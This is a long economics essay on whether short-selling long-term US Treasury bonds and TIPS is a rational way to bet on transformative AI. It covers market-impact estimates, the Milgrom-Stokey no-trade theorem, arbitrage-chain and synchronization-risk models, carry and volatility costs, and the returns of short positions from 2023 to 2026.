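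One way to gauge the effect of short sales is to compare them with the loss bondholders would take if yields rose by one percentage point. If the average duration of the whole $31.8 trillion is about 4, the figure Chow and colleagues used, bondholders would together lose about $1.27 trillion. Selling short $100 billion of bonds with a duration of 20 would add $20 billion, or 1.6%, to the loss other investors are exposed to.

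The discount Sσ²/T is proportional to the number of bonds, so 1.6% more risk means a 1.6% larger discount. Suppose one percentage point of the 30-year yield compensates investors for the risk that yields will change. The short sales then raise the yield by 1.6 basis points if everyone expects them to last as long as the bond. The effect is larger if the investors who respond to price carry only part of the market's risk and the Federal Reserve, pension funds and insurers hold the rest regardless of price.

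| Long-term bonds sold short | Price-sensitive investors carry all the risk | They carry half | They carry a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2 basis points | 3 | 6 |
| $500 billion | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| $1 trillion | 16 | 31 | 63 |
| $5.4 trillion | 85 | 170 | 340 |

Doubling the assumed risk payment to two points would double every figure. The figures may also be too low for sales concentrated in 30-year bonds, for the reason Vayanos and Vila give. The bottom row relies on extrapolating a proportional rule a long way. Even so, the three-point rise that Cotra's timelines implied requires both favourable assumptions and short sales equal to the entire stock of long-term Treasury bonds.

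Government borrowing has effects of similar size. Publicly held debt has been growing by more than $1 trillion a year, according to GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress. At an average duration of 4, each extra trillion adds as much interest-rate risk as short sales of $200 billion in long bonds. The Treasury planned to sell $25 billion of 30-year bonds at a single auction in November 2025, The Dallas Express reported. Four auctions of that size put as many long bonds on the market as believers who short $100 billion. The Treasury can also reduce the supply by buying bonds back. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in August 2026 that it would at least double its buybacks of debt with 10 to 30 years to run, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor. An economist would have to allow for all of this before attributing a change of a few basis points in the 30-year yield to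 beliefs about AI.

Trading volume is a misleading guide to how easily the market moves. A $100 billion short position is small compared with the $1.2 trillion of Treasuries that SIFMA counts as traded on an average day in 2026, but dealers and hedge funds resell much of what they buy within hours or days. High volume lets a believer build the position without much delay or cost, but someone still has to hold the bonds sold short for as long as the position stays open.

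### Whether prices can move without trading

One commenter on the January 2023 essay argued that investors who expected transformative AI soon had too little money to matter, probably less than $1 trillion. Even with $1 trillion, the commenter argued, they would rather buy chip, cloud and AI shares than bet on interest rates, because the shares offered a better return on their capital. They could buy only a small fraction of the industry at current prices, and as prices rose, a larger pool of investors who didn't share the belief would sell to them and hold prices down.

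Basil Halperin, one of the essay's three authors, replied that this argument would in effect rule out anything ever moving a market price. He wrote that prices can change without trading volume, citing the no-trade theorem. In another reply, he argued that prices are set by the best-informed traders, who trade because they have the most to gain, and not by a vote.

Another commenter then asked for a concrete description of a world in which market prices imply transformative AI within 30 years, even though this is a fringe view among hedge fund managers, bankers and billionaires. In such a world, the majority would expect to profit from trading in the opposite direction, and it would have more money than the minority.

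The disagreement model mostly supports the commenters on this point, but it does allow prices to move when the majority changes its mind, when a minority has enough risk tolerance, or when the minority's opponents have little confidence in their own view. One of the essay's examples fits the last case. After the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, although the government had not disclosed that the bomb used lithium. Few investors can have had good reason to believe that it didn't, and the market for a few mining companies' shares was small. A believer who shorts Treasuries, by contrast, is trading in a $31.8 trillion market against many people who are confident that the next 30 years will look fairly normal.

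The two sides also argued over a case where informed traders were outnumbered. After the 2020 US presidential election, prediction markets continued to give Donald Trump a chance of overturning the result. The first commenter and other well-informed bettors bet against him and won, but for a time partisan money outweighed theirs. Halperin objected that some of these markets cap each bet at a few hundred dollars, whereas government bond markets are far larger and have no such cap. The commenter answered that uncapped cryptocurrency markets had shown the same mispricing. The bond market's size doesn't settle the matter for either side, because a large market lets an investor place a large bet but also takes a larger bet to move.

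The appeal to the no-trade theorem is the more interesting part of Halperin's reply, because if the theorem applied, the believers' capital would be irrelevant. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, begin with a grain trader who receives a private report on the state of the crop and has to decide whether to speculate on it. They prove that under certain conditions the report gives nobody a reason to trade. Their illustration is a bet at even odds between two people, here called Anna and Ben. If outcome A occurs, Ben pays Anna a dollar, and if B occurs, Anna pays Ben. A signal with five possible values is related to the outcome, and both know these probabilities:

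| Signal | Probability with outcome A | Probability with outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

The signal is 3, but neither Anna nor Ben sees it exactly. Anna learns that it is 3 or 4, which makes A twice as likely as B. Ben learns that it is 2 or 3, which makes B twice as likely as A. Each thinks the bet is good.

Anna should then consider what Ben's acceptance implies about the signal. If the signal were 4, Ben would know only that it was 4 or 5. He would also know that Anna can identify a 5 and would then refuse the bet, since B is four times as likely as A at 5. So he would infer from her acceptance that the signal was 4, where A is three times as likely as B, and he would refuse too. If Ben accepts, then, the signal must be 3. Ben can infer the same from Anna's acceptance by similar reasoning. The odds at 3 are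 even, so anyone who is at all risk-averse would refuse the bet.

Under the theorem, private information does not lead to trade if earlier trading has exhausted every mutually beneficial exchange, the traders are risk-averse, they agree about what the evidence means, and it is common knowledge that each of them finds the proposed trade acceptable. Common knowledge means that all of them know it, know that the others know it, and so on. Under these conditions, the other side's willingness to trade is a sign that it may know something that makes the trade a bad one to accept.

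Prices can still change. Let q(θ) be today's price of a claim that pays a dollar if θ turns out to be true, and let p(x|θ) be the probability of seeing evidence x if θ is true. Milgrom and Stokey show that after the evidence arrives there is an equilibrium in which nobody trades and the new prices are proportional to

q(θ) · p(x|θ)

Suppose a claim that pays $1 if transformative AI arrives within 30 years costs 5 cents, and the opposite claim costs 95 cents. An AI system then passes a test, and everyone agrees that it was four times as likely to pass if transformative AI will arrive in that time as if it won't. The price of the first claim rises to about 17 cents without any sales, so the change requires no capital from believers. This is the effect Halperin had in mind.

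The price of 5 cents before the evidence arrived came from an earlier round of trading between people with different opinions. If they have logarithmic utility and their total wealth is the same whether AI arrives or not, the price is the average of their probabilities weighted by wealth. If believers hold 2% of the wealth and put the probability at 50%, while everyone else puts it at 4%, the price is 4.9 cents, less than a cent above what it would be without the believers. Milgrom and Stokey stress that in their model the information lies in the change in prices, which doesn't depend on who owns what or on what people believed beforehand, whereas the level depends on both. Chow and colleagues drew their conclusion from the level of the 30-year real yield, so their argument still depends on how much money believers have. The theorem is more relevant to studies of how yields change around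 the releases of AI models.

The theorem also assumes that traders read the evidence the same way. They may start with different probabilities for transformative AI, but they have to agree on how likely a given piece of news would be with it and without it. When the news is public, Milgrom and Stokey show that this is exactly the condition for no trade. For every piece of news x and every pair of outcomes θ and θ′, the ratio

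pᵢ(x|θ) / pᵢ(x|θ′)

has to be the same for every investor i.

Disagreements about AI often fail this test. Two people can read the same test result, and one takes it as strong evidence that machines will soon do most human work, while the other thinks that such systems were always going to pass tests and that the economy will hardly change. The ratio is 4 for the believer, whose probability rises from 50% to 80%, and 1 for the sceptic, whose probability stays at 4%. They now have a reason to trade. In the example above, the price of the claim rises from 4.9 cents to about 5.6 instead of 17, because the majority sees no reason to value the claim more highly and is glad to sell at a slightly better price.

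The first commenter gave Halperin a similar answer. Prices can change without volume when nobody wants to take the other side of the trade, but many investors who reject the AI thesis would take the other side.

Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) criticises the theorem itself for leaving out how prices move from one level to another, since it assumes that every trader can calculate the equilibrium price. This criticism of the model seems right, but it matters less for the bond market, where dealers change their quotes within moments of an inflation report, before much trading has taken place. They can do so because they broadly agree on what a high inflation figure means for bonds, but they have no such agreement about an AI system's test results.

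Believers could move the yield with less capital if other investors treated their selling as evidence. A pension fund manager who has read the public arguments for transformative AI and found them unconvincing learns little when someone who believes them shorts bonds. An AI company employee with unpublished results has private information, so a buyer who knew the source of the order would have reason to hesitate. But the order is mixed in with $1.2 trillion of other Treasury trades that day, and other investors can't tell that the seller knows anything about AI.

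## Why the bet depends on other investors changing their minds in time

According to an April 2023 reply to Chow and colleagues, investors who are sure that transformative AI is close have no reason to short bonds, even if they have enough capital to move the 30-year yield, because the profit would come too late to be of any use to them. If that is right, a low yield is weak evidence about what the best-informed investors expect.

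### The argument that the bet cannot pay

The reply accepts the essay's definition of transformative AI and assumes that investors would share in any explosive growth. It then takes four steps:

1. After transformative AI, an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to investors, because they are dead or very rich.
2. A short position is therefore worth holding only if yields rise before AI arrives and leave time to spend the profit.
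3. Yields will rise early only if many other people come to expect AI, and no investor can count on that.
4. Investors can act on their belief by saving less, but too few of them hold it for this to affect interest rates.

A thought experiment supports the third step. In it, a machine pays out $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever owns the machine on the last day before arrival has no use for the $100, so nobody would buy it that day. A buyer on the previous day would have nobody to sell it to, and the same holds for every earlier day, so the machine is worth nothing now. Economists call this reasoning backward induction. If the machine paid out on an ordinary date, patient investors would bid its price up to almost $100 straight away.

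The fourth step holds up well. The reply puts the world's balance sheets at $500 trillion or more and annual saving at a quarter to a third of world output, which is at least $25 trillion. If a million believers each saved $20,000 a year less, annual saving would fall by $20 billion, or less than a tenth of one percent. It would take about 30 million of them to reduce it by 2%. Professional investors are unlikely to estimate the risk on everyone's behalf. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' appendix about share prices noted that analysts earn money by finding mispriced shares, but nobody pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide to spend their savings.

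The first three steps are more doubtful.

### What a dollar is worth when the bet pays

The April reply treats the first premise as unrealistic and adopts it only to show that the essay's conclusion fails even if its assumptions are granted. The premise is true of extinction, but in the growth case it becomes true only gradually, because people need years of 30% growth to become very rich.

Extra money can also lose much of its value to a believer before an extinction. Suppose a believer lives on savings meant to last 30 years and learns that the world will end in three. They can now spend ten times as much each year, so with logarithmic utility an extra dollar is worth a tenth of what it was to them. An early commenter on the essay doubted that having eight-figure wealth and three years of normal life left would tempt the people who could move the market.

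| When the profit arrives | Value of an extra dollar, compared with today |
|---|---|
| Ten years before a known date of extinction | 33% |
| Three years before it | 10% |
| After extinction | 0% |
| After one year of growth at 30% | 77% |
| After five years of it | 27% |
| After ten years of it | 7% |

The growth rows assume that the believer's own spending rises with the economy. A believer who loses their wages to AI and owns little else would value an extra dollar as much as before, or more. If capital buys a share of AI labour, as in Maresca's race for wealth, money would be most valuable just before transformative AI arrives. New goods could also keep a dollar useful, though a commenter on *agi cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks that new goods have only partly offset the decline in the value of extra consumption in the past.

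All of this assumes that owners keep their property. One commenter on the April reply said that the many investors they knew who expected transformative AI soon gave weight to futures in which property rights survive. Governments that want to build such an AI have a reason to make credible promises to suppliers of chips and talent, since those promises will get them more of both. A donor may not need property rights to survive, because someone who wants to fund AI safety research might value a dollar more in the last few years before transformative AI arrives than today.

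Believers who expect growth don't need other investors to change their minds long before it starts. Output growing at 30% a year would be obvious within months, and if the Ramsey rule is right, yields would rise while a dollar was still worth most of what it is now. These believers would still need the bond market to keep working and their counterparties to pay. Believers who expect extinction need yields to rise before it happens.

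### Whether yields could rise in time

Unlike the machine in the thought experiment, which makes a single payment after AI arrives, a short position gains whenever yields rise, whatever the cause. Companies that borrow to build data centres could push yields up even if no consumers were thinking about explosive growth. The April reply suggests a similar explanation for the historical data, that interest rates may have been high before periods of fast growth because companies had many good investments to make. If so, yields can rise ahead of AI without tens of millions of people saving less.

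A short seller could profit while most investors still thought transformative AI unlikely. In the January 2023 model, raising the probability of its arrival by 2043 from 10% to 20% adds about 0.6 percentage points to the 30-year real yield. An increase of that size would cut the price of a bond with a single payment in 20 years by about 11%.

Trevor Chow, who co-wrote the essay, replied to critics under the name tmychow that their argument would apply to every trade against a wrong price, since all such trades need the price to correct eventually. He said the critics would therefore have to explain why this trade is different, especially in one of the most liquid markets in the world. An example from Halperin, in *All of basil.halperin's Comments + Replies*, helps explain the difference. Someone buys Google shares in 2023 because they foresee a $1 trillion dividend in 2030 that the market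 has overlooked. If other investors notice before 2030, the share price rises and the buyer can sell at a profit. If they never notice, the buyer still collects the dividend. A bet on rapid growth has something similar, since higher short-term interest rates would eventually earn the short seller more on their cash than the bond costs them, but a bet on extinction has no such payout if other investors never notice.

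Another commenter on the essay applied this to market forecasting in general. Traders act early on what they foresee because they expect everyone else to agree once the event has happened, but after an extinction nobody would be left to agree. An asteroid would be different because astronomers could show people that it was coming, but the commenter thought it naive to expect general agreement two years ahead that AI would kill everyone. Bond traders who acted on such a forecast could also lose their jobs if they were wrong, and would be dead if they were right.

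Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wrote that the market would have no chance to correct itself only if an unaligned AI took over practically overnight, and that a believer who refuses the bet for this reason must also doubt that markets are good at picking up information. Another defender of the essay suggested it would be odd to be confident that the few traders needed to move the market could notice nothing while accountants were out of work and artists were storming parliament. This is a good argument against confidently predicting that yields won't move in time. But job losses on that scale could also make households save more, and they would be better evidence of economic upheaval than of extinction.

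Chow recommended shorting Treasuries only to people who think the market will come to expect transformative AI well before it arrives. The two sides largely agree that the bet depends on this condition, but disagree about how likely it is to be met.

### The expected value of the bet

The value of a short position, as a share of its size, is roughly

q · G · v − c · T

where q is the probability that repricing comes before AI arrives, G is the gain from repricing, v is the value of a dollar at that time compared with today, c is the yearly cost of the position and T is the expected number of years of waiting.

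A believer who shorts $100,000 of inflation-linked bonds with a single payment in 20 years, and replaces them as they age, would gain 44%, or $44,000, if repricing raised the yield from 3% to 6%. This example sets v at 0.8 and the yearly cost at a round 1% of the position. If repricing and arrival each have an independent 5% chance of happening in any year, repricing comes first half the time, and the wait for the first of them averages ten years. The expected gain is 0.5 × $44,000 × 0.8 = $17,600 and the expected cost is 10 × $1,000 = $10,000, so the bet is worth $7,600.

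| Yearly chance of arrival | Yearly chance of repricing | Chance that repricing comes first | Average wait | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 10 years | $7,600 |
| 10% | 5% | 33% | 6.7 years | $5,100 |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 4 years | $3,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 29% | 14.3 years | −$4,200 |

Faster arrival makes the bet less valuable but never turns it into a loss. If a is the yearly chance of arrival and b the yearly chance of repricing, q is b/(a + b) and T is 1/(a + b), so the formula becomes

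(b · G · v − c) / (a + b)

The sign of the bet's expected value depends only on the numerator. The bet is worth making if the yearly chance of repricing, multiplied by the gain and the value of money (v), exceeds the yearly cost. In this example, that requires a chance of at least 2.8% a year. If transformative AI arrives early, the investor loses the chance of a profit but also stops paying the yearly cost. Short timelines therefore hurt the bet less than the April reply suggests, unless they also lower v because transformative AI arrives soon after the repricing.

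The table assumes that AI's arrival wipes out the whole gain, which is right only if it causes extinction. Chow and colleagues used a 15% chance of unaligned AI, and in the other 85% of cases arrival brings growth. If yields then rise within a year, when a dollar is still worth 77% of its present value, this adds about $20,000 to the bottom row after another year's costs and turns the loss into a gain of about $16,000. An investor who expects growth can therefore ignore most of the April argument, but it remains a serious objection for someone who thinks that extinction is much more likely than growth and that the market will be slow to notice.

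### Traders who depend on a successor

Few professional traders plan to hold a position until AI arrives. They expect to close it within months or a few years, so they care about what the next trader will pay. Dow and Gorton (1993), in *Arbitrage Chains*, modelled how such traders use information about a distant event. In each period, one trader may have private information about the event but can hold a position only for a limited time. Trading is costly, so the trader buys on good news only if a later informed trader is likely to buy too and push up the price before the first has to sell. Each later trader faces the same decision, and the chain of buyers has to extend to the event.

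A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a chain of informed traders selling to one another can break down when the event they expect is far off. In the example, a security will be worth an extra $100 once the event happens. Each informed trader holds it for a year at a cost of $5, with an 80% chance that another informed trader will be there to buy it at the end of the year. If none is, the trader gets nothing extra for the security.

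The last trader before the event will pay up to $95. The trader a year earlier has an 80% chance of selling for $95, so will pay at most 0.8 × $95 − $5 = $71. For traders in each earlier year, the limit falls to $52, $36, $24, $14, $6 and then 17 cents, seven years before the last trader. Eight years before, nobody buys, even though every informed trader knows the event is coming. Dow and Gorton also conclude that informed traders don't act until the event is close enough, and that the price is wrong until then.

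The April argument is the case in which the final $100 is worth nothing. Even the last trader then refuses to buy, so no chain forms, however near the payoff is. If AI brings growth, the last trader collects, and the only obstacle is how far away the payoff is. That distance alone could explain why traders in 2023 ignored a forecast for the 2040s. If so, they should give the forecast more attention as the expected date approaches.

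The chain of investors joining the bet can also break partway. One early commenter on the essay imagined that most investors who are open to the idea of transformative AI have already shorted bonds, while everyone else is still sceptical. The last to join would then wait years for anyone to follow. Investors who foresee this plateau have a reason not to join, which makes an early plateau more likely.

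### Traders who wait for each other

Longer horizons would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002) model traders who can hold a position for as long as they like and know that the price is wrong and will eventually correct. These traders still wait, because none of them can tell when the others will trade.

The model starts with a correct price. At a random moment the true value of the asset changes, but less rational investors go on trading at the old price. Informed traders discover the error one after another over, say, four years. Each knows how large the error is, but not whether they were among the first or the last to discover it. The old price lasts until a certain share of the informed traders have bet against it. That share shrinks over time as the other investors lose confidence, and eventually the price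 corrects even if no informed trader bets against it.

A trader who bets too early pays the holding cost for longer than necessary, and one who bets too late misses the correction. The best moment comes when

chance of a correction per year × size of the error = holding cost per year

This is the condition from the short-seller example, b · G = c, with a dollar keeping its full value, but b now depends on what the other traders do. If they all wait longer, a near-term correction becomes less likely, and each of them has more reason to wait.

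When traders have no prior idea of when the error began, Abreu and Brunnermeier's solution simplifies to

years until correction = L · (1 − B/(c · n · k))

Suppose the price would correct by itself after 10 years (L), the error is 10% (B), the yearly holding cost is 10% (c), it takes four years for all informed traders to discover the error (n), and half of them would have to trade at the start to correct it (k). Every trader then waits four years after discovering the error, and the price corrects after five. All the informed traders know throughout the fifth year that the price is wrong.

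Backward induction would normally prevent the error from lasting. If everyone knew the final date, they would all plan to trade just before it, then earlier still to get ahead of one another, and the error would disappear at once. The reasoning fails here because the error never becomes common knowledge. After four years, the last trader to discover it may believe they are the first. After eight years, that trader knows that everyone has discovered it, but can't be sure that everyone else knows this too. More time settles that doubt but always leaves a further one about what other traders know.

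Applied to bonds, the model implies that a bond trader has little reason to study AI while other bond traders are watching inflation and the Federal Reserve. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that acting on neglected information isn't profitable, even when traders know it is important. In their companion model of bubbles, rational traders stay in a market they know will collapse. An investor who expects transformative AI might likewise keep holding long-term bonds for now and plan to sell before other investors do.

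But large errors don't last in the model. If the error is 20% instead of 10%, all else equal, traders act as soon as they discover it and the price corrects in less than two years. If the yield should be three points higher, the error that believers claim to see in the bond market is 44% of the price. An error that large would persist only if the holding cost, which includes compensation for risk, were very high or the news took decades to spread.

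In the model, the price is also certain to correct, and the informed traders together have enough capital to correct it. Believers can't be sure of either, which is probably a better explanation than a failure to coordinate for why they don't move the yield.

In the model, traders who have already placed their bets would like to announce the pricing error so that it becomes common knowledge and the price corrects sooner. Abreu and Brunnermeier doubt that others would believe them, since anyone with a position gains from moving the price. Believers in transformative AI have made such announcements. Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds. This could show readers that he was sincere, but they still had to decide whether the forecast was right.

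### Borrowing instead of trading

A believer can avoid relying on other investors by borrowing at a fixed rate and spending the money. Chow and colleagues point out that this works even if an AI takes over overnight and the market never reacts, because nobody is left to repay the debt.

A short sale resembles a loan of this kind, except that the seller can't spend the proceeds. The short seller receives the price of a 30-year bond today and owes the payments later, perhaps when they no longer matter. But the money has to stay in a margin account as security, often at little or no interest, as Abreu and Brunnermeier describe for shares. So a short seller, unlike a borrower, needs the price to fall.

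A long fixed-rate mortgage is the form of borrowing most available to households. Suppose a bank lends $300,000 for 30 years at 6%, and the borrower repays about $21,800 a year. Discounted at 6%, the payments are worth $300,000. Now suppose the borrower believes there is a 3% chance each year that transformative AI will make all later payments irrelevant. To this borrower, the payments are worth about $218,500, so taking the loan is a gain of about $81,500, as long as they have a good use for the money now. If transformative AI doesn't arrive, they have to pay in full. After ten years they will have paid $218,000 and will still owe $250,000.

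Banks lend against a borrower's income and the value of the house, and they won't lend more to someone because that person doubts humanity will survive until 2050. Unsecured loans are smaller, and their higher interest rates offset much of the advantage of borrowing. Borrowing also works only while lenders disagree with the borrower. One commenter observed that if everyone came to expect extinction, lenders might stop offering long-term loans.

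Philanthropists can act on the same reasoning with larger sums. Chow and colleagues call this "impatient philanthropy", a reversal of Philip Trammell's case for patient philanthropy. Trammell argued that donors who care about the future as much as the present should invest their money and give it away much later. Donors who expect transformative AI soon should instead spend or borrow now to pay for work such as AI safety research. They are likely to be limited mainly by how much useful work there is to pay for.

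If about 330,000 households each took out an extra $300,000 mortgage, their combined $100 billion of borrowing would move the 30-year yield by perhaps 1 to 3 basis points. That is about half the effect of short sales of the same size, because borrowers repay mortgages gradually and the loans' duration is about half that of long-term bonds. Believers can therefore gain from a long-term interest rate they consider too low while barely changing it.

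## What it costs to hold a bet against long bonds for years

Unlike a household with a fixed-rate mortgage, a short seller doesn't know in advance what waiting will cost, because the cost depends on short-term interest rates, which can change while the position is open.

### The trade, step by step

Suppose a hedge fund wants to short $100,000 of 30-year Treasury bonds that yield 5.3% and trade at face value. It borrows the bonds from an owner such as a pension fund, usually through a dealer, and sells them. It gives the lender the $100,000 from the sale as collateral, plus some margin of its own. The lender pays interest on this cash at about the short-term rate, and the hedge fund pays the lender the coupons it would have received from the bonds. At a short-term rate of 4.0%, the hedge fund receives $4,000 a year and pays $5,300. If yields don't change, it loses $1,300 a year, or 1.3% of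 the position, and this yearly loss is called the position's carry.

Those rates are close to the actual ones. The 30-year yield was 5.295% on 23 November 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), and the German market report *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026) puts the Federal Reserve's policy rate at 4.00%. A 30-year bond at that yield has a duration of about 15, so the short seller breaks even if the yield rises each year by

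(5.3 − 4.0) / 15 ≈ 0.09 percentage points

Loans of bonds often last only a day or a few weeks, so the hedge fund has to keep renewing them. If many traders want to borrow the same bond, its lenders can pay less interest on the cash they receive in exchange. A private investor whose broker pays no interest on that cash loses the full 5.3% a year and needs the yield to rise by 0.35 percentage points a year to break even.

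Futures and swaps avoid the need to borrow the bond but cost about the same. The seller of a futures contract agrees to deliver a bond at a later date for a price fixed today. A dealer could borrow $1,000 at 4.0%, buy the bond, collect $53 in coupons and deliver it a year later at a net cost of $987, so competition keeps the one-year futures price near $987. If the bond is still worth $1,000 at delivery, the seller loses $13. Treasury futures mostly trade only a few months ahead, so a believer would have to keep replacing each contract with a later one.

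In an interest-rate swap, the believer pays a fixed rate for, say, 30 years and receives the short-term rate. If the fixed rate is 5.3% and the short-term rate is 4%, they again pay 1.3 points a year more than they receive. If short-term rates later rise above 5.3%, they receive more than they pay each year, without having to sell the swap.

### Real yields or nominal yields

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument concerns real yields, so the most direct bet is to short TIPS. Someone who shorts ordinary bonds is also betting on inflation. Suppose AI raises real yields by one percentage point but makes goods so much cheaper to produce that expected inflation falls by one point. The nominal yield doesn't change, so a short position in ordinary bonds gains nothing, while one in 30-year TIPS gains about 17%. A short position in ordinary bonds can also gain when real yields don't change, because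 nominal yields rise if investors come to fear that the government will inflate its debt away.

A short seller of TIPS has to compensate the lender for actual inflation. In late 2026 the real yield was about 3.2% and consumer prices were rising by 3.7% a year, so the short seller owed about 6.9% a year and earned 4.0% on the cash. The position therefore cost 2.9% a year, more than twice as much as shorting ordinary bonds. With a duration of 19, the real yield has to rise by 0.15 percentage points a year for the short seller to break even. Shorting TIPS would cost the same as shorting ordinary bonds if inflation fell to about 2.1%, because both would then pay the same return.

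### Funds that short bonds for their investors

Chow and colleagues suggested that private investors could use exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Investors could short LTPZ, which holds long-dated TIPS, or buy TBF, which shorts Treasury bonds with more than 20 years to run. They could also buy leveraged versions of TBF, either TBT (twice) or TTT (three times). According to Pensions & Investments' *TTT* (2026), TTT aims for minus three times the daily return on an index of these Treasury bonds. Over longer periods, its return can be very different from minus three times the index's return.

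Suppose TTT has $100 and shorts $300 of bonds. The bonds fall by 2%, and the fund gains $6. To remain three times short, it must raise its short position to $318. The next day, bond prices rise 2.04%, back to where they started, and the fund loses $6.49, leaving its investors with $99.51. The fund shorts more bonds after prices fall and fewer after they rise, so it loses a little on every reversal. The same rule helps when bond prices fall steadily, because the fund keeps adding to a winning position.

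Leaving out interest and fees, an investment in TTT is multiplied over T years by approximately

(P_T / P₀)^(−3) · e^(−6s²T)

where P is the bond price and s is its yearly volatility, the standard deviation of its returns. With a volatility of 15%, the second factor takes away about 13% a year. For TBT the exponent is −3s²T and the loss is 6.5% a year, and for TBF it is about 2%. MyPlanIQ's *ProShares UltraPro Short 20+ Year Treasury* (2026) calculates that TTT lost 94% between March 2012 and June 2026, even with dividends reinvested. The 30-year yield was higher at the end of that period than at the start.

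### Carry or volatility

A carry of 1.3% a year is small compared with movements in bond prices. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026) reports that the 30-year yield rose by 0.22 percentage points in a single week. That rise earned short sellers enough to cover about two and a half years of carry. The yield then fell by 0.185 percentage points over the next six trading days. A believer who shorted at the year's highest yield, 5.664% on 5 October, had lost about 5.5% of the position by 23 November. Carry added less than 0.2 percentage points to that loss.

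Volatility also lowers a short seller's average return. In an example from *US-Staatsanleihen*, a 30-year bond loses about 13% of its price when its yield rises from 5.37% to 6.37%. If the yield falls by one point instead, the price rises by about 16.5%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the short seller loses 1.6% on average, which is more than a year's carry.

Carry becomes more important with time because it accumulates as c · T over T years, while the typical random swing in the position's value grows only as s · √T. The two are equal when T = (s/c)². In the table, only the short-term rate varies, while the 30-year yield stays at 5.3% and volatility at 15%.

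| Short-term rate | Carry per year | Yearly rise in yield needed to break even | Years until carry equals a typical swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | gain of 1.0% | none | never |
| 5.3% | 0 | 0 | never |
| 4.8% | cost of 0.5% | 0.03 points | 900 |
| 4.0% | cost of 1.3% | 0.09 points | 133 |
| 2.0% | cost of 3.3% | 0.22 points | 21 |
| 0% | cost of 5.3% | 0.35 points | 8 |

At late-2026 rates, volatility is a much larger obstacle than carry over any period a trader is likely to care about. The cost of carry may also shrink, because investors expected the Fed to raise its rate in December and several more times by mid-2027. The two-year Treasury yield, which is roughly the average short-term rate they expected over the next two years, was 4.78%.

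The bottom row resembles the years from 2010 to 2015. A fund of Treasury bills, which mature in a year or less, returned slightly less than zero in each of those years, according to Total Real Returns (2026). Short sellers therefore earned nothing on their cash and paid the whole yield of the bond. TBT lost money in five of the six years, though falling yields caused much of the loss.

Volatility mainly limits how large a position a believer can hold, while carry helps determine whether the position is worth holding. If repricing raised the nominal 30-year yield from 5.3% to 8.3%, the bond's price would fall by 33%. A believer who expects a dollar to be worth 80% as much by then needs a 5% chance of repricing each year to cover a carry of 1.3%. Adding the 1.6% average loss from volatility raises the required chance to 11%. Someone who expects the market to notice AI at some point in the next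 30 years, but has no idea when, would struggle to justify a trade that requires such a high chance each year.

### The profit estimates of January 2023

Chow and colleagues estimated the profit from a three-point rise in yields by multiplying three by duration, which overstates large price falls.

The estimate that $1 trillion is at stake in the Treasury market holds up reasonably well. It covers only bonds with more than ten years to run. If yields rose from 4% to 7%, a fairly typical one with 22 years left and a 3% coupon would lose about 35% of its price, less than the 46% its duration implies. The same correction lowers the total from $1.1 trillion before rounding to about $850 billion. Delay would matter as much as this error, since waiting ten years at a carry of 1.3% a year would cost a short seller 13% of the position.

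They also calculated that LTPZ, a fund with a duration of 20, would fall by 60%. A single-payment bond of that duration would fall by only about 44%, which is a better estimate for the fund.

The third estimate was a 162% gain on TTT, which they called "mouth-watering". They multiplied a three-point rise by a duration of 18 and by the fund's leverage of three. With the correction for large moves, the bonds would fall by about 40% instead of 54%, and the gain on TTT then depends on how long the fall takes:

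| Time over which yields rise three points | Gain on TTT, before interest and fees |
|---|---|
| One day | 120% |
| One year | about 300% |
| Five years | about 135% |
| Ten years | about 20% |

These figures assume 15% volatility throughout. The 162% estimate was too low for a repricing that takes one year and far too high for one that takes ten. One commenter on the essay pointed out that even the full 162% would amount to only 10% a year if it took ten years to arrive.

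TTT has made money since the essay appeared. MyPlanIQ's figures imply a price of about $73 at the start of 2023, and Stock Analysis' *ProShares UltraPro Short 20+ Year Treasury (TTT)* (2026) lists $79.63 on 18 November 2026. With dividends included but not reinvested, the gain was between 34% and 42%. Treasury bills returned 19% over the same period with almost no risk.

### What shorting LTPZ has returned

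The short position in LTPZ is the closest match to the essay's argument, because it is a bet on long-term real yields without built-in leverage. Its return can be calculated from the interest on the cash from the sale and the fund's total return, which includes the dividends a short seller has to pay. Both figures come from Total Real Returns, with the Treasury-bill fund's return as a proxy for the interest.

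| Year | LTPZ | Treasury bills | Gain on the short, as a share of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +0.96% | +4.94% | 3.98% |
| 2024 | −4.80% | +5.19% | 9.99% |
| 2025 | +4.00% | +4.15% | 0.15% |
| 2026, to late November | −6.63% | +3.33% | 9.96% |

A believer who shorted $100 of LTPZ at the start of 2023 and left the position alone would have owed $93 by late November 2026. The $100 from the sale would have grown to about $119 in Treasury bills. The profit would have been about $25, or roughly 6% of the original position a year. A fee of 1% a year for borrowing the shares would have lowered it to about $21.

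Long-term real yields had risen by about 1.6 percentage points, a little over half the increase that Cotra's timelines implied. That rise alone cuts the price of a bond with a single payment in 20 years by about 27%, and the short seller kept nearly all of that gain because short-term rates were high. In 2023, for instance, holding the short position cost about 4.9% (a 1.6% real yield plus 3.3% inflation), almost exactly what Treasury bills earned. A private investor whose broker paid no interest on the cash would have made only $7.

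The profit built up unevenly. According to PIMCO's *15+ Year U.S. TIPS Index Exchange-Traded Fund* (2024), LTPZ rose from $58.62 at the end of December 2022 to $62.32 on 1 February 2023, leaving the short seller down 6% in five weeks. The fund had fallen to $51.01 by the start of November, then recovered to $57.20 by the end of December. Its volatility over the three years to April 2024 was 16.8%.

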